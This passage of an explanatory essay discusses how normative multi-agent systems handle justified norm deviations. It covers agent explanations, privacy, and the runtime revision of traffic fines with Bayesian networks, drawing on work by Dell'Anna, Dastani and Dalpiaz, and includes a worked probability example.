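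Explanations can also weaken a norm. In the pragmatic society without explanations, at least 90 per cent of agents came to follow several limited norms, such as ringing for urgent calls, for relatives and in the emergency room. With explanations, a single broader norm, "always ring", replaced these. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as an improvement in overall payoffs. But agents that could explain themselves stopped making a distinction that was useful when a stranger called for a chat. In such calls, the caller and the phone's owner together lose 1 if the phone rings and gain 1 if it stays silent. If a city accepted every explanation for speeding, drivers might similarly stop treating 50 as the normal speed.

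Neither simulation tests made-up explanations. Ajmeri and colleagues have their agents always reveal their context truthfully, but suggest studying white lies in future work, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. They also acknowledge that always revealing context threatens privacy.

Agents can protect privacy a little by citing norms instead of circumstances. Agrawal and colleagues found that their agents revealed about 20 per cent less of the context than those of the earlier study, while cohesion after 3,000 steps was about 74 per cent for both. A taxi could likewise tell other drivers "medical emergency" without revealing the passenger's symptoms. But the less an agent reveals, the harder its claim is to check, so the city may need access to details that other drivers don't need.

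### Changing the norm or the sanction

If many agents deviate from the same norm for good reasons, waiving their fines one by one may not be enough. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) presents a mechanism that adjusts sanctions while a system is running. In its example, cars circle a two-lane ring road, and the city wants short lap times and few halted cars. The city fines cars that exceed 50 km/h or keep less than 2 metres from the car ahead.

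The mechanism records who obeys each norm and whether the city reaches its objectives. It uses these data to train a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of some events depends on others. The network estimates how likely the city is to reach its objectives when cars obey or violate each norm, in light or heavy traffic and with or without an obstacle. If that probability falls below a level the city has chosen, the mechanism changes the fines and observes the results.

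It does not always raise them. A high enough fine would make every car comply, but Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a norm can be ineffective or even harmful when everyone obeys it. If the city does better when cars break a norm, the mechanism tries to increase violations by lowering the fine. They propose six strategies for choosing the changes, and two of these can give opposite advice. Suppose the network has learned the following probabilities, which are invented here, that the city reaches its objectives:

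| | Cars keep their distance | Cars follow too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Cars obey the speed limit | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cars exceed the speed limit | 0.80 | 0.20 |

One strategy is to aim for the combination of behaviours most likely to meet the city's objectives. Here, that is keeping a safe distance while exceeding the speed limit, which has a probability of 0.80, so the city would lower the fine for speeding and raise the one for following too closely. Another strategy is to evaluate each norm given how cars behave now. If only 20 per cent keep their distance, the city reaches its objectives with a probability of 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46 when cars obey the limit, and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.32 when they exceed it. Under this strategy, the city would therefore try to reduce speeding. In this example, the city should get cars to keep their distance before it relaxes the fine for speeding.

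The mechanism predicts how agents will react to a new fine from an estimate of how much each type of agent would pay to break a norm. If taxis with dying passengers would pay up to 100 and late taxis up to 10, a fine of 20 stops only the late ones. But the amount an agent would pay is a poor measure of whether its deviation is justified. A rich owner who speeds for show might pay 500, and any fine high enough to stop him would also stop the taxis with dying passengers, unless the city waived it for them.

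Dell'Anna and colleagues report that their 2020 mechanism quickly found optimal revisions in a traffic simulator. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes an earlier version for a single norm, which reached a solution faster than methods that did not use information about agents' preferences. The 2020 mechanism assumes perfect monitoring, norms that do not conflict, and accurate estimates of preferences that stay the same over time, none of which a city would have.

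Justified deviations create two further problems for the network. First, its data cover lap times and halted cars but not whether a passenger survived, so it cannot learn what emergency speeding achieved. Second, agents choose when to deviate. If taxis speed mostly on dry roads and the network has no weather data, it will attribute the good results of dry roads to speeding and may recommend a lower fine for everyone. The procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues labels waived cases, so the city could reduce both problems by leaving those cases out of the data and reviewing them separately.

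Such a review would look at the reasons as well as the number of cases. Suppose a year's records for one zone contain 300 speeding cases. In 180 of them, the emergency service had told a taxi to take a patient straight to hospital. In another 20, there were other good reasons, each different. In 90, the taxi was running late, and in the remaining 10, the driver was protesting that the limit makes no sense on that road.

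The 180 cases justify a written exception, because the reason recurs and the emergency service's instruction is easy to verify. The city should keep waiving fines in the 20 mixed cases, since any wording that covered them would also cover many other cases. The 90 late taxis are a reason to change the fine or the monitoring, and automatic revision of sanctions is most useful here. For the protesters, whether they are right matters more than how many there are, so the city should examine the road's accident record. It may find that the limit itself is wrong, which no change to the fine would fix.

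The same group has also studied how to revise the norms themselves. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) presents a method for switching between norms that designers have defined in advance. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses records of a system's behaviour to write and revise conditional prohibitions with deadlines, so designers don't have to list the alternatives beforehand.

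A mechanism that learns by trying out sanctions will sometimes try bad ones. In a simulator, a fine that is too low causes a virtual traffic jam, but on a real road it can lead to injuries before anyone notices the mistake in the data. Frequent changes to the sanctions also make it harder for drivers to predict one another's behavior. The city could therefore test revisions in a simulator and adopt the successful ones on fixed dates, with enough notice for drivers and taxi companies to adjust.
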